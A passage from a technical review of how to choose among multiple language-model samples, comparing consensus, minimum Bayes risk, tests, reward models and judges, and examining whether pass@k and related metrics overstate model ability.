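On MATH-500, Ontalvilla and colleagues also tested selection without clustering, choosing the sample whose embedding was closest to the centre of the whole pool or the one farthest from it. With 256 samples from Llama 8B, the closest sample was correct 63.9% of the time, the farthest 30.0%, and a random sample 52.8%. Outliers were therefore much more likely to be wrong, and avoiding them accounts for at least part of the gain.

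For Llama, choosing the sample closest to the overall centre worked as well as clustering. With 256 samples from Qwen 8B, however, clustering scored 89.9% and the closest sample 85.3%, less than one point above random choice. Ontalvilla and colleagues' Qwen 8B results therefore don't support their conclusion that clustering adds little.

### Agreement and factual accuracy in summaries

Summaries can agree with each other and still misreport an article. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines agreement with a check against the source. Its system, ConSUM, generates 16 candidate summaries and another 64 used only for comparison. It measures agreement using MENLI, a metric that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. It also scores each candidate with FENICE, which extracts factual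 claims from a summary and compares them with the article. The final score weights agreement at 75% and the source check at 25%.

The choices were scored with FIZZ, a separate automatic measure of factual accuracy. On CNN/DailyMail, with candidates sampled from three older summarisation models, the average score was 39.4 for an ordinary sample, 47.3 for the choice based on agreement alone, and 52.4 for the combination. The source check alone scored higher, at 55.8, but this comparison may favour it because FIZZ and FENICE work in similar ways. The best candidate in each pool averaged 84.2, so all of these methods missed most of the possible improvement on this metric.

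Human ratings showed much smaller differences. Three annotators rated BART summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5. The average factual accuracy was 4.79 for BART's ordinary output, 4.74 for agreement alone and 4.87 for the combination. Agreement did raise the informativeness rating, from 4.19 to 4.31. With only 50 articles and ratings already close to the maximum, differences of 0.05 or 0.08 in factual accuracy are weak evidence.

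Soetedjo and colleagues report strong agreement among the annotators, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. However, they used only the two annotators who agreed most on each article, which inflates that figure.

The small drop in rated accuracy when summaries are selected by agreement alone could be chance, but agreement could plausibly cause errors. If most samples contain the same invented detail, a summary that repeats it is more similar to the others than one that correctly leaves it out. Comparing samples can therefore remove occasional inventions, but removing a shared one requires information from outside the pool, such as the article.

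### When the typical output is not the best one

On hard problems, the best output may be the unusual one. In *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) drew five programs per HumanEval problem from GPT-3.5. When exactly one of the five was correct, universal self-consistency and a method based on shared words each chose it only 13.9% of the time. Random choice would have picked it 20% of the time. The weighted vote in the formal geometry study by Yue and Qu had the same weakness.

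A typical output can also be a poor compromise. In an example from Eikema and colleagues, a customer's router keeps losing its connection, and the model must write either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picked a response that mixed the two. To see how this can happen, suppose a pool contains five emails, four lists of steps and one mixture. Two texts of the same kind have a similarity of 0.6, an email and a list have 0.1, and the mixture has 0.5 with everything. The average similarity to the other nine texts is then 0.37 for an email, 0.31 for a list and 0.50 for the mixture, so the method picks the mixture even though it is only one of the ten samples.

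Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 pools of responses, each containing several kinds, such as questions and offers, or paragraphs and lists. They checked whether the response that minimum Bayes risk decoding chose was also the most typical of its own kind. This was true in only 36% of pools with BERTScore, which compares texts through word embeddings, and 48% with BLEURT, a trained similarity metric. A response can fail this test and still be good, so these figures do not measure errors directly.

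One of their remedies is to count low similarities as zero. In the router example, a cutoff of 0.55 reduces the mixture's score to zero, so an email is chosen instead. They also tried clustering the responses before choosing one and giving less weight to comparisons between different kinds of text.

On MT-Bench, a set of varied instructions, a model judge compared the chosen responses with GPT-4o's. The cut-off raised the win rate on single-turn instructions from 76.3% to 90.0%. It lowered the win rate on instructions with a follow-up turn, from 71.3% to 70.0%, and on AlpacaEval, another set of instructions, from 96.5% to 96.1%. The large single-turn gain therefore does not reliably indicate how much the cut-off helps in general.

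For some tasks, choosing the most typical output is the wrong goal. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, asking the model to choose the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised ROUGE-1 by another 2.2 points on government reports and 1.3 on television transcripts. The references for the government reports were about 500 words long, so part of that gain may come from choosing longer summaries. Still, a reader who wants a thorough summary may prefer one that includes an important fact most samples omit, even though that fact lowers its agreement with the other samples.

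Wang, Li and colleagues give several samples to a language model and ask it to write a new output from the parts that most of the samples share, instead of choosing one sample. With five samples from GPT-3.5, this method scored 74.5% on HumanEval, compared with 69.8% for a random sample and 70.5% for universal self-consistency. With GPT-4, the advantage over universal self-consistency was only one point, 87.1% against 86.1%. On news summaries, the method raised GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 from 37.3 to 38.6.

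The merged text is a new output, so it can be correct even when every sample is wrong, and the pool's coverage does not limit its score. It can also introduce an error that none of the samples contained. Because the instruction is to keep what most samples share, merging still favours a common mistake over a rare correct idea.

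## How well can tests, reward models and judges pick the output?

A selector can catch errors that most samples share if it has evidence from outside the pool, such as a program's test results, a proof checker's verdict, a reward model's score or a language model judge's opinion. In several recent studies, selecting with these signals recovers more than three-quarters of the headroom. Unlike proof checkers, tests, reward models and judges also accept some wrong outputs, and a larger pool contains more wrong outputs that they would accept.

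The share of headroom that a selector recovers is

$$\frac{\text{selected score}-\text{single-sample score}}{\text{oracle score}-\text{single-sample score}}$$

Random choice recovers 0% on average and perfect choice recovers 100%. A selector that does worse than random choice has a negative share.

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared several selectors on the same programs. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote five programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, and Hu repeated this three times, giving 2,888 pools of five programs. The first program was correct in 72.3% of the pools, and at least one of the five was correct in 84.1%. The last two columns count the pools in which the selector replaced a wrong first program with a correct one, and those in which it replaced a correct first program with a wrong one.

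| Selector | Score | Recovered share | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 80.5% | 69% | 235 | 0 |
| Judge from the same model family | 75.8% | 30% | 199 | 98 |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0% | 23% | 80 | 2 |
| Smaller judge from another family | 74.3% | 17% | 175 | 118 |

Results from the public tests, the examples that come with each problem, matched the official result for 93% of programs, compared with only 53% for the model-written tests. The judges found many correct programs but also discarded many other correct ones, which cancelled at least half of their gains.

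### The limit set by false acceptances

Suppose a sample has a 0.20 probability of being right and passing the tests, and a 0.05 probability of being wrong but passing anyway. A system draws samples until one passes, then returns that sample. Each sample passes with probability 0.25, so the returned sample is right with probability 0.20/0.25, or 80%. A larger budget can't raise this figure, because every passing sample has the same 20% chance of being wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* to show that imperfect tests limit what repeated sampling can achieve.

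Iyengar gives the exact result for a limited budget. If a sample is right and accepted with probability $a$, and accepted at all with probability $s$, then $N$ samples yield a correct output with probability

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The table applies this to the example, assuming that the tests accept every correct program.

| Samples allowed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
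| Coverage | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| Correct program returned | 20% | 35% | 61% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

With few samples, the tests work almost as well as an answer key. The gap grows with more samples, when the system has usually found a program that passes the tests but may still be wrong. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it accepts no wrong proofs. It sometimes rejects a correct proof, for instance by running out of time, but more samples can usually make up for that.

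To measure the limit on real programs, Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, to accept or reject samples. They then checked the accepted programs with the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, even unlimited sampling could not match a single sample from GPT-4o. Most of this effect came from tasks with poor tests. For example, the original tests for one task contained only whole numbers, so a program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed.

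Returning a wrong program can also be worse than returning nothing. For a single problem, drawing more samples doesn't change the share of accepted programs that are wrong, but across a benchmark that share rises, because the easy problems produce an accepted program early and the later attempts all go to hard ones.

Suppose that on an easy problem, 90% of samples are right and accepted and 1% are wrong and accepted, while on a hard problem the figures are 1% and 4%. With one attempt at each problem, the system returns a right program 45.5% of the time and a wrong one 2.5% of the time. If it can keep sampling until a program is accepted, it returns a right program 59% of the time and a wrong one 41% of the time. If returning a wrong program does as much harm as returning a right one does good, it is best to allow at most two attempts per problem.

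Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined. The best limit also depended on the model. For the Code Llama models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

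### Stronger models and model-written tests

Iyengar re-analysed the HumanEval data for 17 models and measured the share of wrong programs that the original tests accept. That share rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, though they are harder to detect. If a strong model were right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong at these rates, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

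A similar problem affects reward models that accept any answer above a fixed score, but it is easier to correct because the threshold can be adjusted, whereas a test suite has none. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama 3.1 70B passed a fixed threshold more often than those from Llama 3.1 8B. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9.

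Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests and left open how well model-written tests would perform. Hu's results suggest that model-written tests are much weaker, and writing more of them may not help. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined prompts with a false premise, where a model's tests can contain the same misunderstanding as its programs. With 64 candidate programs per problem, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 did not change the rate of avoidable wrong choices on HumanEval+ and lowered it by only 2.6 points on MBPP.

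### Why best-of-N can get worse as N grows

Extra samples never lower the chance of a correct output on a given problem when tests that only accept or reject pick the output. They can lower it when a reward model picks, because the highest scores may be the least reliable.

In a made-up example, 49% of samples are correct and get a medium score, 50% are wrong and get a low score, and 1% are wrong but get the top score. The reward model ranks a random correct sample above a random wrong one 98% of the time. Best-of-N returns a correct sample when the N samples include at least one correct one and no top-scoring errors, which has probability $0.99^N-0.5^N$. This is 49% with one sample, 93% with six, 61% with 50 and 37% with 100.

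Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements of so many outputs would have been expensive, so they used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels, then selected outputs by the trained models' scores. As they picked the best from a larger number of outputs, the trained models' scores kept rising, but the gold-standard score rose and then fell. This is called over-optimisation, and it also explains why Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries got worse at very large N.

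A formula shows which errors matter. Let $Q(u)$ be the chance that a sample is correct when its reward score is higher than a share $u$ of the model's samples for that prompt. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the standard result that best-of-N then has an expected score of

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ is the probability density of the highest rank among $N$ samples. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1.1% of scores half the time. Performance can therefore fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere. A fall close to the top matters only at large $N$.

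Gui and colleagues also analyzed reward scores that equal true quality plus an independent random error. If the errors are normally distributed, more samples keep helping. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from high quality, and the quality of the selected output eventually drops back to that of a random sample. If the errors are largest for bad outputs, best-of-N can do worse than random choice even with normal errors.

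The study then tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 existing samples per prompt. The samples in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+. Eurus-RM-7B did best with two samples and lost 5.9 points by 32. Three other reward models made the result worse from two samples onwards, and had lowered it by between 7.6 and 17.1 points by 32. Over-optimisation was therefore uncommon with up to 32 samples, but severe where it occurred. These results don't rule it out for larger pools.

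In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an older reward model to pick from up to 512 outputs of Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Their remedy is to penalise unusual outputs. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted its prediction error from the reward. With this penalty, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error worked better there, with 22.1% accuracy at 512 samples.

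### Checking compared with voting

Voting is especially weak when a question has many correct answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about cause and effect. A typical question gives a graph with arrows from causes to effects and asks for any set of variables to control for when measuring one variable's effect on another. Often several sets work, which splits the correct votes. In the paper's example, 60% of samples are valid but divide evenly among four answers, and the other 40% all give the same invalid answer, so a vote over many samples returns the invalid one.

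The program CALVER checks each sample's reasoning against the rules for causal graphs and returns the sample with the highest score, or the first of them if several tie. On 126 questions with eight samples each, CALVER picked a valid sample 42.1% of the time. On the same samples, a majority vote and a reward model each did so about 31% of the time, and a language model acting as judge did so 27% of the time. For one of the tested models, CALVER's lead over the majority vote grew from 7.7 points with two samples to 25.4 with 32.

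In this test, CALVER and the grader applied the same rule to the same graph, an advantage few real verifiers have. A harder test described the graph in a story, so CALVER had to rely on each sample's reconstruction of it. CALVER still scored higher than the vote, at 50.9% against 33.3%. But when the text stated the graph plainly enough to extract, computing the answer directly from the graph scored 92.8%, against 83.7% for selecting among samples.

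Most questions have no such program to check them, so judges are the remaining option. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with judging on the same four samples per problem. The samples came from open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance exam questions. Half the problems were altered versions of the originals. When the four answers disagreed, the much larger gpt-oss-120b read one solution for each distinct answer, without seeing the vote counts, and picked one.

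This judge beat the majority vote by 5.6 points on GSM8K, 9.6 on MATH-500 and 12.7 on JEEBench. A stricter procedure, which required the judge to quote the problem and check every condition, gained only 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. When the small models used the stricter procedure on their own samples, they scored two to three points below the vote.

A vote is already evidence, so a judge needs stronger evidence to overrule it. In a GSM8K trial, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time, which makes the odds of being correct about 32 times higher for the three-vote answer. A judge should therefore overturn a 3–1 vote only if it is more than 32 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. This ratio was 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b on GSM8K, but only 1.6 for the small models. A 2–2 tie requires only a ratio above 1,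 and most of the reversals under the strict procedure came from ties and other weak splits.

gpt-oss-120b had also helped to vet the altered problems by solving them, which could have favoured it. Its lead over the vote was about as large on the original problems, so this doesn't explain the result. A more serious gap is that Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well gpt-oss-120b answers the original problems itself. If it does better alone, the main reason left to sample the small models is cost.

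### Dividing a budget between samples and checks

Every call to a judge uses computing time that could have gone toward generating another sample. Iyengar studied this trade-off with existing samples from Llama 3.1 70B and verdicts from eight language-model judges, and counted each verdict as using the same computing time as one sample.

On GPQA, judging each sample by the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the final score by 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, the extra verdicts changed the score by at most 0.3 points. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges mostly repeated the same mistake.

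With the total budget fixed, always using nine verdicts scored 1.7 points below the best division of the budget on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below on GPQA. Always using one verdict scored 0.1 and 2.6 points below the best division, respectively. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, first measures the error rates on a trial set with known answers, drawing 32 samples per question. It then chooses the division with the highest predicted score. On new questions, it came within 0.1 points of the best division on both benchmarks.

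The best way to use a judge can also depend on the number of samples. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, rejecting every attempt that a judge rated below 0.5 lowered the single-attempt success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The judge rejected some correct attempts, and there were no other attempts to use instead. With four or more attempts per issue, SPLIT chose a strict threshold.

The choice of selector also matters. Selecting by a score that combines many judges and reward models gave a correct MATH-500 answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when selecting by the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the combined score gave a correct answer only about 43% of the time, less often than selecting by a single verdict per sample.

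### Finding a correct sample and recognising it

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that more samples can raise coverage without making a correct sample any easier to recognise. In the simplest case, only one of two possible outputs, A and B, is correct, and the model produces each half the time regardless of which is correct. Twenty samples almost certainly include the correct output, but they give no evidence about whether it is A or B, so a selector with no other information is right only half the time.

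A weak signal can be enough to pick the correct output if it can be sampled repeatedly with independent errors. If a judge prefers the correct output in 60% of comparisons, the majority of 101 independent comparisons is right about 98% of the time. Real judges tend to repeat their errors, as Iyengar's MATH-500 results show, so repeating the comparison usually helps much less.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano made eight attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Models acting as judges first rejected attempts that looked wrong and then compared the rest in pairs. This raised the score from 67.0% for a single attempt to 76.4%, close to the coverage of 79.0%. With only one comparison per pair, the score was 75.5%.

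Better information helped the judge more than repetition did. On a fixed set of attempts from a Qwen model, access to the project's code raised the judge's accuracy on pairs of correct and wrong attempts from 54% to 59%, and raised the share of headroom recovered from 24% to 40%.

The table shows the recovered share for the judges in this study and for the vote and the larger judge in the study by Agrawal and colleagues.

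| Benchmark | Selector | One sample | Selected | Coverage | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Majority vote | 85.1% | 88.5% | 94.5% | 36% |
| GSM8K | Larger judge | 85.1% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 96% |
| MATH-500 | Majority vote | 51.6% | 56.4% | 68.8% | 28% |
| MATH-500 | Larger judge | 51.6% | 66.0% | 68.8% | 84% |
| JEEBench | Majority vote | 20.5% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 16% |
| JEEBench | Larger judge | 20.5% | 36.7% | 41.8% | 76% |
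| SWE-bench Verified | Judges | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| MATH, two hardest levels | Judges | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
| miniF2F-hard, formal proofs | Judges | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |

The miniF2F-hard gain could be due to chance. A system that ran a proof checker on every sample would recover 100%, while the weighted vote in Yue and Qu's geometry study recovered 31% by the same measure.

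Shares from different studies are comparable only if they start from the same baseline. Agrawal and colleagues measure headroom from the majority vote instead of a single sample, and by that measure their larger judge recovers 93%, 78% and 71% of it on the three benchmarks. The share also depends on the size of the pool, because extra samples raise coverage even when they don't improve the selected score. When there is little headroom, the share becomes unstable. In Hu's test on GPQA Diamond, coverage with five samples was only 3 points above the score of the first sample, so a one-point change in the selected score would change the recovered share by about 33 percentage points.

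## When does a multi-sample score overstate ability?

Coverage correctly measures what a system with a perfect checker could return. It is a weaker measure of ability, though researchers also use it that way, arguing that a model that finds the right answer once in 1,000 samples must be able to solve the problem. Some right answers are lucky guesses, and a success that rare will rarely help a user who gets only one answer.

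### Guessing without reading the problem

In Brown and colleagues' data, Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of 128 MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) suspected that much of this gain was luck, because a fairly small set of common answers accounts for many MATH problems. They built a baseline that submits the $k$ most common answers in MATH's training set, whatever the problem.

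With 1,000 guesses, this list contained the right answer to 73% of the 128 problems. Every Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters, did worse than the list. Llama-3-70B-Instruct did much better, with a coverage of 97% at 1,000 samples. To measure what a model adds to guessing, Yona and colleagues calculate

$$\frac{\text{model's coverage}-\text{list's coverage}}{1-\text{list's coverage}}$$

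For Llama this is 24/27, or 89%, and for the Pythia models it is negative.

They also took ten samples from Llama and filled the other 990 attempts from the list. Coverage was 91%, so replacing those 990 guesses with real samples added only 6 points, or about eight problems. Most of the benefit of sampling came from the first few samples.

The reasoning behind correct answers supports the guessing explanation for weak models. Yona and colleagues read ten Pythia-12B outputs with correct final answers and found faulty reasoning in nine. One output went from "10 = 4x" to "x = 5", which happened to be the right answer. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, had checked 105 correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90%.

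On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, the list eventually beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, partly helped by drawing its guesses from training questions of the same type. The list also never repeats a guess on either benchmark, while 1,000 samples from a model contain many repeats. A model that loses to the list may therefore be repeating a few wrong answers rather than guessing at random.

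Guessing inflates a multi-sample score less when there are more possible answers. The table gives the chance that at least one of several random guesses is right if all answers are equally likely and guesses can repeat.

| Possible answers | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29% | 97% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The AIME competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, belongs in the second row. FrontierMath answers are usually much harder to guess. Passing a full set of unit tests by luck is also very unlikely, although weak tests accept some wrong programs. But guessing can work on some free-text questions. Yona and colleagues give the example of asking which land mammal has the longest tail. Anyone could eventually answer correctly by listing land mammals until they reached the giraffe.

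### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Using coverage to measure ability has caused a long dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. The starting model is called the base model.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with one sample, but the base models overtook them, often within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 samples. In one training run, the single-sample score on the training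 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage at 256 samples fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, raised coverage at every number of samples.

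Guessing doesn't easily explain these results. Code benchmarks showed the same reversal. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning on grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

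#### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that coverage overstates base models' ability by counting correct answers reached through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than its base model at every sample count tested, up to 1,024.

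Rewarding right answers can improve a model's reasoning even if the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose that 20% of samples use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use unsound reasoning, which gives the right answer 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.42. Samples with sound reasoning score 0.48 above that on average, and samples with unsound reasoning score 0.12 below it, so a method that reinforces above-average samples will tend to make sound reasoning more common.

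This argument shows that the average share of sound samples should rise, but that average can rise even if the model stops solving some problems altogether. The argument also doesn't explain the reversal on code, where luck plays little part. The CoT-Pass@K result also depends on how well a small judge model can assess thousands of long solutions. The result is good evidence that ordinary coverage exaggerates the base model's lead on mathematics, but weaker evidence that the base model has no real lead.

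#### Training for longer

Another reply was that the training runs had been too short. The developers of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for an unusually long time, reported that longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested ProRL and several other models using a stricter standard of evidence.

Coverage at 50 samples and coverage at 51 come from the same batch of outputs, so separate error bars at each point cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang calculated a 95% confidence band for the whole curve of differences between the trained and base models. A crossing counted only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some number of samples and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, only one met this standard, and only narrowly.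 None met it after a correction for testing multiple models.

The limit on output length also affected the comparison. Base models tend to write longer outputs, and an output that hits the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base model for DeepScaleR-1.5B hit the limit in 30.6% of its samples, and DeepScaleR hit it in 12.2%. The curves did not cross at that limit. They crossed at 16,000 tokens, but without statistical support, and at 32,000 tokens the crossing was well supported.

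Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. DeepScaleR fell behind its base model between the 11th and 61st sample, and ProRL between the 12th and 63rd, so longer training had not prevented the reversal. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss with up to 128 samples.

In a further experiment, Yang trained several versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 samples per problem. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and stayed behind. A version trained to imitate written solutions outperformed the base model at every sample count.

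#### Where the lost problems go

Two AIME problems in Yang's data show how a trained model can improve greatly and still lose coverage. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 samples. After ProRL training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 samples and the other in none.

| Samples per problem | Coverage of the pair, base model | Coverage of the pair, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 41% |
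| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

The table treats the observed rates as exact, so it gives the second problem no chance of being solved after training. In Yang's data, training improved performance on hard problems on average. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model had solved and the trained model did not. On these, the trained model kept returning the same wrong answer, often the one the base model already favoured. It still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

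*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a way this could happen. If a model rarely finds the right answer to a problem, a training run with few samples can settle on a wrong approach before a right one appears. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theorem that could reconcile the earlier findings. Under its assumptions, the curves cross if and only if training causes losses across a sufficiently dense range of very hard problems.

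Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 256 samples. The model began solving some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had previously solved. Chance explains part of the change in both directions, since a problem with a 0.2% success rate fails all 256 samples about 60% of the time.

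Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data in that run, the average single-sample score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight training samples had failed, coverage at 256 samples rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Results from other changes to training support the same conclusion. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) penalise wrong answers more heavily than they reward common right ones, and report gains in both accuracy and coverage on five mathematics benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher single-sample scores and higher coverage at 256 samples for three model families. Its method includes guidance from a teacher, so the gains may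 not come from reinforcement learning alone.

The reversal occurs in some models, but it is less general than it appeared in the first plots. It shows that training made certain problems harder to solve. Training may still have helped with other problems, because total coverage can fall even when a model solves some new ones.

### Coverage at a required success rate

Part of the dispute arises because a multi-sample score can count a problem as solved whether the model succeeds once in 1,000 samples or every time. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves with a success rate of at least $\tau$. At $\tau=0.2$, a problem counts only if at least 20% of samples are correct.

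In their example, model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a single-sample score of 50%. B also scores 50% at both $\tau=0.2$ and $\tau=0.8$, while A falls from 100% to zero. With more than one sample, A's ordinary coverage is always higher than B's, so coverage doesn't show B's advantage at $\tau=0.8$.

If $G(\tau)$ is the Cover@τ score, ordinary coverage is a weighted average of it over all thresholds:

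$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

With one sample, all thresholds have equal weight, so the single-sample score is the area under the Cover@τ curve. With 128 samples, half of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.54%. All-k reliability is also a weighted area under this curve, but its weight is $k\tau^{k-1}$, so it depends mostly on high thresholds. With eight samples, half of its weight falls on thresholds above 91.7%.

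Dragoi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several reinforcement learning methods and tested it on mathematics problems unlike its training data. The table gives averages over five tasks from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated problems. GRPO is a standard training method, and KL-Cov adds a penalty that helps keep outputs varied.

| Model | Single-sample score | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
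|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

On one of these tasks, a probability task, the starting model had much higher coverage than the trained ones at large sample counts. Its Cover@τ score was also strong at thresholds below 1%, but had dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 2.5%, so its lead came from problems that it almost never solved. The test set had only 30 possible answers, so many of those successes may have been guesses.

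Cover@τ does not check the reasoning, and its threshold is arbitrary. At $\tau=0.2$, a problem with a 21% success rate counts toward the score, but one with a 19% success rate does not. Cover@τ also needs many samples to estimate success rates reliably. With 16 samples, a problem with a true success rate of 15% has about a 21% chance of reaching the 20% threshold.

### The best of several noisy scores

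Such errors become much larger when researchers take the highest of several estimated success rates. Suppose five identical models each have a 5% chance of answering a problem correctly in a single sample, and a model solves the problem if at least two of its 16 samples are correct. Each model has a 19% chance of solving the problem by luck, and at least one of the five does so 65% of the time. Someone who credits the group with its best result on each problem would conclude that the models have different strengths. The ROUGE gain from choosing among equally good summaries has the same cause.

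Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, tested for this error in a real group. They trained five versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text, changing only the random seed, and drew 16 samples per problem from each version on 240 geometry problems. At a required success rate of 10%, choosing the best version for each problem scored 11.3 points higher than using the single best version for all of them.

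To estimate how much of this gap was noise, a shuffling test pooled the 80 right-or-wrong results for each problem and divided them at random into five groups of 16. This keeps the difficulty of each problem but removes any real difference between versions. The shuffled results still produced an average gap of 9.6 points. A gap at least as large as the observed one appeared in 7.4% of shuffles, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. A second test, which allowed some versions to be better overall, gave a similar result.

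A simpler check used half of the samples to choose the best version for each problem and the other half to score that version. The gap shrank from 11.3 to 2.0 points. Methods that chose a version based on the problem's text or image produced no detectable gain.

This does not prove that the five versions were equally good at every problem. In simulations with a true gap of about 5 points, each test detected the gap only half the time with 16 samples per version, and 90% of the time with 64.

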